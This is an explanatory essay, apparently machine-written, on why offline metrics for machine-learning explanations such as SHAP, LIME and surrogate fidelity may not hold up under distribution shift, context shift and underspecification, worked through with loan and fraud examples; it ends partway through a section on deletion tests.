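# Why offline evaluations of machine-learning explanations may not hold in deployment: distribution shift and context dependence

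## Explanations, offline metrics and two kinds of shift

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model gives its outputs. Some explanations rank the input features by importance, some replace the model with a simpler stand-in, and some give reasons in words. The method that produces an explanation is called an explainer. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, and doctors use them to check whether a predicted diagnosis rests on relevant evidence. Lenders may be obliged to use them, because a creditor in the United States who refuses a loan must send the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring that these reasons reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

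Researchers mostly judge explanations offline, by computing a score (an offline metric) on stored data without the real users or the real task. In deployment, the data, people and stakes are different. An evaluation transfers if its conclusion still holds in the new setting, and it can fail to transfer for several separate reasons.

### Learning from examples, and the held-out score

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will default. The lender collects past loans, each with inputs X (income, debt, missed payments) and an outcome Y (repaid or defaulted). A computer then searches a large set of candidate rules for one that makes few errors on those loans, and the rule it selects is the model. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) likewise presents learning as selection from a set of hypotheses by their performance on a sample.

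The rule's error rate on those same loans is too low, because the search chose the rule for doing well on them. The usual remedy is to keep some loans out of the search and measure the error rate on those. The model is already fixed before it is tested on these held-out loans, so measuring its error only requires estimating a mean, as *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out. With 10,000 held-out loans, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one) puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95 percent probability. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) notes that such a bound holds for any model, learning algorithm and training set. This is why the field trusts held-out scores, and why the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *The Emerging Science of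 Machine Learning Benchmarks*, can describe machine learning as depending on "one simple trick", the split into training and test sets.

The guarantee holds only if the held-out loans are independent draws from the population that the model will serve. Credit data break this condition. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, so applicants whom the last model refused never enter the training data for the next one. Credit-scoring researchers call this problem reject inference (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training or evaluation data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

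If a metric for explanations is an average over stored cases, it is a good estimate of the same average over future cases of the same kind. It does not estimate the average over a different population, or a different quantity such as how well people make decisions when they see the explanation.

### One loan application, two explainers

Let the lender's model compute the risk of default, in percentage points, as

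risk = 20 − 0.2 × income + 0.5 × debt + 3 × missed payments

with income in thousands of dollars, debt as a percentage of income, and missed payments over the past two years. The lender refuses anyone above 30. (Nobody needs an explainer for a formula this short. Real models may have thousands of features and no formula that a person could read.) The average applicant earns 50, owes 20 and has missed one payment, which makes a risk of 23. One particular applicant earns 40, owes 30 and has missed three payments. That makes 36, and a refusal.

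To explain why the output is 36 and not 23, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) divides the 13-point gap among the features. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Income contributes 2 points, debt 5 and missed payments 6. These numbers are a feature attribution, which gives each feature's contribution to the output.

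Credit is harder to assign when features interact. Suppose another model adds 12 points only if heavy debt and missed payments occur together. If the features are added one at a time, whichever comes second appears to contribute all 12. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order and gives each feature 6. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for sharing a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. The proof assumes some way of representing an "absent" feature. The loan example does this by setting the feature to its average, but the theorem does not specify which average to use.

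*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different explainer, LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case by switching off some of its features. For a text, this means deleting words; for the loan, it could mean inserting average values. LIME runs the model on every copy and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs by minimising the weighted sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs, with a limit on how many features the linear model may use. On the lender's formula, with all three features allowed, the fit would return the same 2, 5 and 6 because the formula is already linear. On a model with nonlinear effects and interactions between features, the two explainers can disagree.

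LIME's small linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the one being explained. It imitates that model only near one case, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a good local imitation is not necessarily a good global one. A global surrogate for the lender's model might be the rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments". If the rule and the model agree on 970 of 1,000 stored applications, the rule's fidelity, a typical offline metric, is 97 percent.

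### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually does, and fidelity is faithfulness in the special case of surrogates. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Usefulness is how much it improves the outcome of the task it serves. An explanation can have any one of these three properties without the others, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that papers have often conflated faithfulness with plausibility.

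If a refused applicant receives the exact weights of a model with two thousand features, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but it persuades nobody and doesn't help the applicant decide what to do next. As an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg point to text generators trained to imitate human-written explanations. Nothing in that training ties the text to the model's computation. Such a generator might write "debt too high for income" when the model refused the applicant because of their postcode, and an applicant who then paid off the debt would be refused again.

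An explanation that is only useful is harder to picture, but Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that comes close. It highlights random content words in the model's input when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning, but a reader who sees a comma marked as decisive rightly grows suspicious. In those cases the explanation improves the decision even though it is neither faithful nor plausible. A system could do this reliably only if it could detect when the model was wrong, but any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right has a weaker effect of the same kind. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness.

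Many offline metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, which has no agreed definition. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues require it to match the model's behaviour on a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The difference between reasoning and behaviour matters because a purely behavioural test cannot distinguish two models that reach identical outputs by different internal processes. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that common behavioural measures, including tests that delete the features an explanation identifies, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

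Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies and loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for a given model and task, or for a given region of the inputs. This weaker standard is sensible, but a score that holds for one region may not hold for another.

### Three levels of evaluation

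Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. Loan officers would decide on real applications with and without explanations, and the lender would measure its losses in each case. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of doctors making diagnoses and a homework-hint system judged by students' later test results. They also suggest comparing the results with how much explanations written by people would help, which is a demanding baseline. Application-grounded evaluation measures usefulness directly, but it is slow and expensive and takes up experts' time.

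Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them simpler tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or identify which change to the input would alter the output (counterfactual simulation). Laypeople can do these tasks, so studies can recruit more participants at lower cost. The tasks are not interchangeable, because choosing between explanations rewards plausibility, while forward simulation comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

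Functionally grounded evaluation, which includes offline metrics, involves no people. It measures a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, the depth of a decision tree or the fidelity of a surrogate. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Without such validation, nobody knows whether the proxy reflects explanation quality.

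Their paper left open which proxies suit which applications. They imagined building a large matrix of real tasks and methods, with measured performance in every cell, and using it to infer what makes two tasks alike. The factors they suggested included how much time a user has, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. If such factors matter, we cannot assume that a proxy that worked for bedside diagnosis will also work in a bank.

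### When the data change, and when only the context does

Write P(X, Y) for the probability of meeting inputs X together with outcome Y. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) × P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y)

Distribution shift is a difference between P(X, Y) in the training or evaluation data and P(X, Y) in deployment. The standard types, summarized in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), differ in which factor of P(X, Y) changes.

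| Type | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A lender opens its doors to students. Incomes are lower, but people with a given record repay as often as before. |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Winter raises the share of patients who have flu. Flu itself looks the same. |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | In a recession the same kinds of people apply, and more of those with a given record default. |

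Many authors call concept shift "concept drift", and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift". They also associate covariate shift with problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift with problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

Label shift can harm a model's predictions more than its definition suggests. Suppose 80 percent of flu patients cough and 20 percent of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu, a coughing patient has a 31 percent chance of having it. If four in ten have flu, the chance rises to 73 percent. A model that learned the first figure would then be badly wrong, even though the symptoms of flu have not changed.

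Concept shift is the hardest type to notice. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Someone who sees only the new pictures, without labels, cannot tell that anything has shifted. The same chapter describes a lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default, and who starts lending on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before. The lender's own decisions have changed both P(X) and P(Y given X). If refusal notices truthfully gave sneakers as the reason, applicants would change shoes even sooner.

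Context shift is a change in the users, task, costs, interface or procedure around a model, and it can happen while every input stays the same. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) describes an online shop where analysts review the purchases that a fraud model flags as doubtful, a setting that later experiments in this report also use. In a hypothetical comparison of two explainers on the same purchases, the analysts let 2 frauds through and block 10 honest purchases with explainer A, and let 5 frauds through and block 3 honest purchases with explainer B. They make fewer errors with B, 8 compared with 12. But if a missed fraud costs $200 and a blocked honest purchase costs $20, the errors cost $600 with A and $1,060 with B. A is the better choice whenever a missed fraud costs more than two and a third times as much as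 a blocked honest purchase, and no metric computed from the model and the purchases alone includes that ratio.

A change of user can have the same effect. An attribution that leads a developer to a faulty feature may mean nothing to a customer. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, observe that an explanation can be correct but useless for a given task, and that researchers rarely acknowledge context when they choose metrics.

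### Three ways an offline result can fail

An offline result can fail in deployment because the explanation stops matching the model, because the model stops matching the world, or because a faithful explanation does not help the people who use it. Sokol and Vogt describe a similar division by Murdoch and colleagues into descriptive accuracy, predictive accuracy and relevance. Each failure needs a different repair (respectively, a new explanation, a new model or a new design for the user), so it helps to know which has occurred.

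*The explanation stops matching the model.* The rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" had a fidelity of 97 percent on the lender's old applicants, because heavy debt and missed payments mostly went together in that population. Suppose students now start to apply. The model gives a student who earns 15, owes 60 and has never missed a payment a risk of 47 and refuses the loan, but the rule would grant it. If 400 of 1,000 student applications are like this and the rule and the model disagree on 10 others, fidelity is 59 percent. Fidelity is lower only because P(X) has changed, since the model and the rule are the same as before.

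The problem is subtler for attributions. Suppose the average student earns 20, owes 50 and has missed no payments, for an average risk of 41. The original applicant's debt contributes −10 points relative to the students, but it contributed +5 relative to the old applicants. The model, the applicant and the output of 36 are unchanged, and both contributions are correct for their comparison group. An explainer that still uses last year's averages will report +5.

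*The model stops matching the world.* Fidelity depends on the inputs, the model and the surrogate, but not on outcomes, so a pure concept shift leaves it unchanged. In the recession, the rule would still match the lender's model 97 percent of the time while the model's predictions went wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) makes the related point that higher fidelity means an explanation better captures how the model currently decides, but does not establish that the model relies on the intended evidence.

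A faithful explanation can still be valuable here if its reader knows the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy score could not reveal the problem.

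*A faithful explanation does not help the task.* This can happen with no distribution shift, an accurate model and an exact explanation. The refused applicant receives the true attribution: missed payments 6, debt 5, income 2. The largest contribution is from missed payments, the only factor the applicant cannot change, because they are in the past. The applicant needs to know that cutting debt from 30 to 18 percent of income would lower the risk to 30 and secure the loan. This follows from the model, but the attribution does not include it. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model has a different problem, because the same attribution shows how the model arrived at 36 but not whether 36 is right for this person.

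## What theory allows one to conclude from an offline score

An offline score describes cases already examined. A lender who uses it to choose an explainer for next year's applications is generalizing to new cases, and the examined cases alone do not determine how to generalize.

### Two rules that fit the same observations

Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. The natural conclusion is that all emeralds are green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a rival predicate, "grue", which applies to an emerald if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined at t or later, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

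Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with, so the date in grue's definition is not enough to rule it out. Goodman also defined "bleen" as "blue if examined before t, green otherwise". Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the odd word. Goodman's explanation for why we extend "green" rather than "grue" to new cases was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have a long history of extending it successfully. A predicate is projectible if we may legitimately extend it to new cases.

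*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) finds that the problem with dated colours also arises with ordinary descriptions. Suppose a language model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. It may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about supplied texts, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Each description fits every item on the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer wants a memo that depends on finding current law. More questions written by the same rule might not show which description is correct.

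The lender's rule, "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments", agreed with the model on 97 percent of the old applications. That result fits both "this rule imitates the model" and "this rule imitates the model where heavy debt and missed payments go together". Only the first description implies that the rule would also imitate the model on the students, who had heavy debts but no missed payments and so correspond to the blue emeralds. Ten thousand more of the old applications would have narrowed the margin of error around 97 percent without favouring either description.

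Entrenchment helps little with a new explainer or a new market, because neither has a history. Reynolds does not offer another general criterion. He only asks evaluators to state what they are extending, and from which cases to which, so that others can look for a difference that would invalidate the extension. When the score is an average, probability theory gives a precise way to do this.

### Reweighting a score for a new population

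Let s(x) be the score of the explanation for case x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a surrogate, s(x) is 1 if the surrogate agrees with the model on x and 0 if it doesn't. If P(x) is the probability of meeting case x in the stored data, the offline score is the average

F(P) = Σ P(x) × s(x)

where the sum runs over all possible cases. In deployment the probabilities are Q(x), and the score that matters is F(Q) = Σ Q(x) × s(x). As long as P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is, we can multiply and divide by P(x):

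F(Q) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × s(x)

This is also an average over the old distribution, but with each case weighted by Q(x)/P(x). An evaluator can therefore estimate the deployment score by multiplying each stored case's score by its weight and averaging the results. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) calls this importance weighting and describes it as mostly a tool for covariate shift.

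Suppose an explainer has a faithfulness of 0.95 on common cases and 0.40 on rare ones, and 90 percent of the stored cases are common. Its offline score is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

If deployment brings equal numbers of common and rare cases, the score is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675

Weighting each common case by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each rare case by 0.5/0.1 = 5 turns the first figure into the second. The model, the explainer and each explanation are the same in both calculations. Readers could calculate the second figure if the evaluator published the separate scores, 0.95 for common cases and 0.40 for rare ones, but not from 0.895 alone.

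Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Among 1,000 stored cases, the 100 rare ones now carry half the total weight. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the sample is now about as informative as 360 unweighted cases. If deployment were 90 percent rare cases, that number would fall to about 123.

The derivation also assumes that s(x) is the same function in storage and in deployment. Retraining the model breaks this assumption, and so does using an explainer such as SHAP if its comparison group changes with the population. The weights must also account for whatever makes the score vary. If the rare cases in deployment differ in kind from those in storage, the evaluator has no reason to expect a score of 0.40 on them. If the score depends on outcomes, each case is a pair (x, y), and the evaluator needs weights for pairs unless P(Y given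 X) has stayed the same.

### Cases that the stored data lack

If deployment contains a kind of case with P(x) = 0, the weight requires a division by zero. Say a fifth of deployment cases are of such a kind and the rest have the old 90/10 mix. Then

F(Q) = 0.8 × 0.895 + 0.2 × u

where u is the average score on the new kind. Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, F(Q) could be anything from 0.716 to 0.916, and no amount of old data will narrow that range.

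The weighted estimate becomes unreliable even before P(x) reaches zero. If one stored case in a thousand is of the new kind, each such case gets a weight of 200, and the estimate depends heavily on a handful of explanations.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that existing bounds on error under shift become loose, and impossible to estimate from samples, when the two distributions cover different cases. They redefine the shifts in terms of optimal transport, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn P into Q. This measure can be finite even if P and Q share no cases. But it describes only the inputs, and s(x) for an unseen x could still be anything. Inferring s(x) from it requires assuming a connection between new cases and old ones, for instance that similar cases have similar scores. That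 assumption is again a rule of extension, which cannot be verified from the old data.

### How far an average can move

An evaluator who doesn't know Q in detail may still be able to limit how different it is from P. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. It equals half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)|. For scores between 0 and 1,

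|F(Q) − F(P)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is because the change in score is Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × s(x), so only cases that gained probability can raise the score. Since s(x) is at most 1, they can raise it by no more than the total probability gained, which is TV(P, Q). Swapping P and Q gives the same limit for a fall.

In the example, the distance is 0.4 because the rare cases rose from 10 to 50 percent of the total. Under the bound, the score could fall by as much as 0.4, from 0.895 to 0.495. It actually falls by 0.22, which is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.40). It would fall by the full 0.4 only if explanations scored 1 on the cases that became rarer and 0 on the cases that became more common.

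The bound also lets us use a change in score to calculate a minimum distance between two populations. The fidelity of the lender's rule fell from 97 to 59 percent when the students arrived, so the two populations are at least 0.38 apart. But a steady score is no evidence that the populations are close, and a shift can even improve the score. For example, if 99 percent of cases were common ones, the score would be about 0.94.

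Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a result in the other direction. Suppose an explanation predicts about as well as the truth on average, to within ε, but has a region of inputs where its excess loss averages δ. Moving a share λ of the probability onto that region makes the explanation's overall excess loss at least λδ − ε. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.04. Li uses "fidelity" to mean agreement with the true relationships in the data, but the algebra still holds if the model being explained takes the place of the truth. Li's conclusion that a small shift is enough to defeat any single explanation seems too strong, because the theorem establishes that a damaging shift exists, not that deployment will move that way. By the total variation bound, a small shift can also move the average score only a little. The experience of the people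 in the bad region, whose explanations were poor all along, can change a lot.

Researchers on domain adaptation, the study of models that move between populations, have bounds of the same form for a classifier's errors. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues in which the error in the new population is at most the sum of

- the error in the old population,
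- a distance between the two input distributions (the survey's version is twice the total variation distance), and
- a term for how much the true labels of the same inputs differ between the populations.

Checking the last term requires labels from the new population. For a surrogate's fidelity, however, the term is zero, because the "true label" is the output of the model being explained, and that model gives the same output for the same input in both populations. Fidelity is therefore easier to extrapolate to a new population than accuracy is.

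The distance is still a problem in practice because, as the survey notes, no finite sample suffices to estimate it for arbitrary distributions, and it makes the bound very loose. With thousands of features, even two samples from one population may have no case in common. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replaced it with a distance that counts only sets of inputs on which two candidate classifiers could disagree. An evaluator estimates this distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier fails, the estimated distance is small. The estimate requires no labels, but it depends on the kind of classifier. In one of the survey's illustrations, a linear classifier cannot separate two samples that a nonlinear one separates fairly well.

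A sharper result exists for dictionary-based explainers, such as sparse autoencoders, which describe a neural network's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a learned list. The list is learned from in-distribution inputs, and the network may use different directions on other inputs, such as text in another language. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this mismatch as a distance Δ between the subspace that the list covers and the subspace that the network now uses. They prove that the avoidable loss, meaning the activity that the list misses beyond what even the best list of the same dimension would miss, lies between two multiples of Δ². Total variation gives only an upper bound on the damage, whereas this result also gives a lower bound, so any mismatch causes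 some loss, provided the network's main directions stand out clearly from the rest. The theorem covers this geometric loss, which Lim and colleagues use as a proxy for faithfulness. Experiments are needed to determine whether a smaller Δ also improves results on tests that intervene on the network.

### Models with equal scores can differ elsewhere

All of this assumes the model is fixed, but developers retrain models, and a held-out score does not determine which model retraining will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance.

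Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day early on, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only that rate. It is 0.2 both for a model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and for one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two models fit the first weeks identically. Yet by the standard equations, 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak under the first model and less than 5 percent under the second. A faithful explanation of the first model would attribute the outbreak to long illness, and a faithful explanation of the second would attribute it to fast transmission, but early data are not enough to tell which is true of the disease.

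D'Amour and colleagues found something similar with real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants, many of which are near-duplicates because people inherit them together. Developers usually group the near-duplicates and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The predictors performed comparably on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank. Their performance varied far more on participants outside that group, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better than random choice on the other data.

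The correlation is low partly because the models being compared were nearly tied to begin with. It shows only that held-out scores cannot be used to choose among good models; they may still separate good models from bad ones. But the choice among good models matters for explanations. Each of these predictors is linear, so a list of its variants and weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, and two such lists may have few variants in common.

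Li shows a milder version with SHAP. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model, all with low error. In the formula, credit utilisation contributes slightly more than delinquencies (25 against 24), but SHAP ranked delinquencies higher for two of the models, a support vector machine and a convolutional network. The same two features still ranked highest for all five models. When features are correlated, like the duplicate genetic variants, models can differ much more.

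D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which a model performs best on the available data by learning the wrong behaviour. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which doctors mark suspicious lesions. The best held-out performance on such data requires using the ink, so a retrained model would use it too, and an explanation that reveals the fault in one model suggests that others have it. Underspecification does not support that inference from one model to another. If the lender's January model relies on missed payments, the February model may rely on debt with the same accuracy, and a faithfulness score from January then describes a model no longer in use.

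### Transporting a causal effect

The usefulness of explanations is the difference they cause in an outcome, so measuring it means comparing decisions made with and without them. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when the result of such an experiment carries over to a population where nobody has run one. They call this transportability.

In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the age-specific effects using New York's ages:

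P\*(y given do(x)) = Σ P(y given do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here z is age, do(x) means that the researchers set the treatment to x, and the asterisk marks New York. This has the same form as the reweighting formula above, with causal effects in place of scores.

Suppose explanations prevent 6 bad decisions per 100 among a lender's new loan officers and 1 per 100 among its experienced officers. On average, they then prevent 5 per 100 in an office where 80 percent of the officers are new, but only 2 per 100 where 20 percent are new.

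Suppose the experimenters recorded job titles instead of experience. In the first office 20 percent of officers have the title "senior", and in the second 80 percent do. If titles reflect experience in the same way in both offices, the saving in the second office is 2. But the second office might promote people sooner, and its staff might be no more experienced than the first office's. Then the saving is still 5, and reweighting by title would give the wrong answer. The titles are the same in both cases, so the lender can't use them to determine which formula is right. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language proficiency as a stand-in for age, and conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

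The formula changes again if explanations themselves change z, as they might change how long an officer spends on an application. The overall distribution of z in the new office then gives the wrong weights. Under further assumptions about what differs between the offices, the right weights are the distribution of z among officers there who use explanations.

To distinguish such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram, a graph of causes and effects with an extra marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Given the diagram, a set of algebraic rules determines whether the effect is transportable and what researchers must measure in each population. Researchers have to draw the diagram from their knowledge of the subject, and if they mark every variable out of caution, they can transport nothing from the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim admit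 that this demands a lot, but they think the alternative is worse, because researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### Two sound studies that do not join up

A lender rarely has a single study linking an offline score to better lending. It may have one study linking the score to the quality of explanations and another linking that quality to decisions. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each link does not amount to good evidence for the whole chain.

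Findings from separate studies may not combine to support a conclusion about the final product. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it has the texts, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Neither study covers drafts that leave out a controlling case. If a fifth of the drafts do so, and the lawyers' procedure does not include a fresh search, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both findings are still true. Something similar has happened in practice. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built, but an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, later found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

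The chain can also fail when the links do meet. Let B be an explainer's offline score, D the quality of an explanation in deployment, and Z the final outcome. Then

P(Z given B) = Σ P(Z given D, B) × P(D given B)

where the sum runs over the possible values of D. The first study supplies P(D given B). The second supplies P(Z given D), which is not the quantity in the formula. Substituting it is justified if Z is independent of B given D, meaning that once we know the quality of an explanation, the score of the explainer that produced it carries no further information about the outcome.

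Suppose explainer A has the higher offline score and gives 10 unfaithful explanations per 100, while explainer B gives 40. In a second study, loan officers spot 90 percent of the unfaithful explanations from the two explainers together. From these results, we would expect the officers to miss 1 unfaithful explanation per 100 with A and 4 with B. But suppose B's unfaithful explanations are crude and the officers spot all 40, while A's are plausible and they spot only 5 of the 10. They still spot 45 of 50, or 90 percent, but they miss 5 with A and none with B. Both studies are right, but a lender who combined them would choose the wrong explainer.

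This pattern is plausible because tuning an explainer for a high offline score may well leave the errors that are hardest to detect, and those may also be hard for people to detect.

The second study's outcome may have been too coarse. Counting crude and plausible errors separately would have made the mismatch obvious, and Reynolds accepts this as a repair. It works only if the study kept enough detail to separate the two kinds of error and someone suspects that the distinction matters. (Reynolds also proposes a written record for checking such joins, which a later section discusses.) The alternative is to drop the chain and measure the final outcome directly, in the setting where it matters. That supports a decision about one workflow but doesn't show whether the offline score predicted anything.

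### Recomputing the score on deployment inputs

Many faithfulness scores need no true labels, so an evaluator can compute them on new data, whereas much of this pessimism assumes that only old data are available. To compute a surrogate's fidelity, the lender needs only the new applications, the model and the surrogate. It can therefore measure F(Q) directly on the day the applications arrive, without predicting it from stored data or waiting years to see who defaults. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 new applications put the measured fidelity within 4.3 percentage points of the true figure with 95 percent probability, which is enough to tell 0.675 from 0.895.

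Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define faithfulness only for a specified population, the one that the system will serve. One of their measures, consistency, is the probability that two cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction, where the second case is drawn at random from that population. An explainer for an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Dasgupta et al. advise against deploying an explainer without checking it on the target population, and they show why with census records split into two groups with different shares of high earners. Of four explainers, Anchors (which states conditions sufficient for a prediction) was the most consistent in one group, at 0.934, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 0.885.

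Dasgupta and colleagues' estimates need only unlabelled cases, but sometimes a great many of them. Consistency measures whether cases with the same explanation get the same prediction, so the evaluator has to see the same explanation more than once to estimate it. When they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain itself, its true consistency was 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases. If every explanation is unique, consistency cannot be estimated. They prove, using a version of Goodman's riddle of induction, that two explainers can agree on every finite sample even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

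In practice, evaluators group similar explanations together, and the grouping affects the score. SHAP is provably perfectly consistent, because its contributions always add up to the output. Yet on the census data its estimated consistency was 0.02 without grouping, 0.15 when Dasgupta and colleagues grouped explanations by feature ranking, and 0.95 with another grouping. A recomputed score may therefore fall because explanations have become more varied, even though they are no less faithful.

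Within these limits, recomputing deals with the failure in which the explanation stops matching the model. The lender would see its rule's fidelity fall to 59 percent among the students and could fit a new rule to the model's outputs, again without labels. Lim and colleagues' proposed repair for dictionary-based explainers likewise uses only unlabelled activations from the new inputs. Recomputing after each retraining also addresses underspecification, but only with respect to the match between explanation and model. Recomputing assumes that the metric measures faithfulness, and it requires deployment inputs, so it cannot replace a forecast when the lender is still deciding whether to enter a market.

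Checking fidelity on each new batch of data does not reveal that a model has stopped matching the world. In the recession, fidelity would stay at 97 percent on every batch. Fidelity can also mislead about which model to trust. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a test on housing data in which a network and a linear surrogate that imitated it were trained on the middle 80 percent of incomes. The surrogate predicted better than the network on the highest incomes but worse on the lowest. To notice that its model has gone wrong, the lender needs repayment records, which arrive late and never exist for the applicants it refused.

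A recomputed score, even on new cases, also does not measure whether explanations help anyone. Its calculation includes no loan officer and no costs, so a context shift does not change it.

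## Tests that alter the input, and the unnatural cases they create

Recomputing a faithfulness score on deployment inputs is useful only if the score measures faithfulness. The most widely used metrics for feature attributions delete or replace parts of each input and measure how the model's output changes. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the test itself can cause a distribution shift, even if the stored data and the deployment data are identical.

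### A deletion test, step by step

If an attribution has found the features that a model relies on, removing them should change the output a great deal. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. For a photograph that the classifier labels "goldfish", the evaluator follows these steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the attribution.
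2. Replace the top few with a baseline value, such as grey, and record the new probability of "goldfish".
3. Replace more and more pixels until none of the original image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

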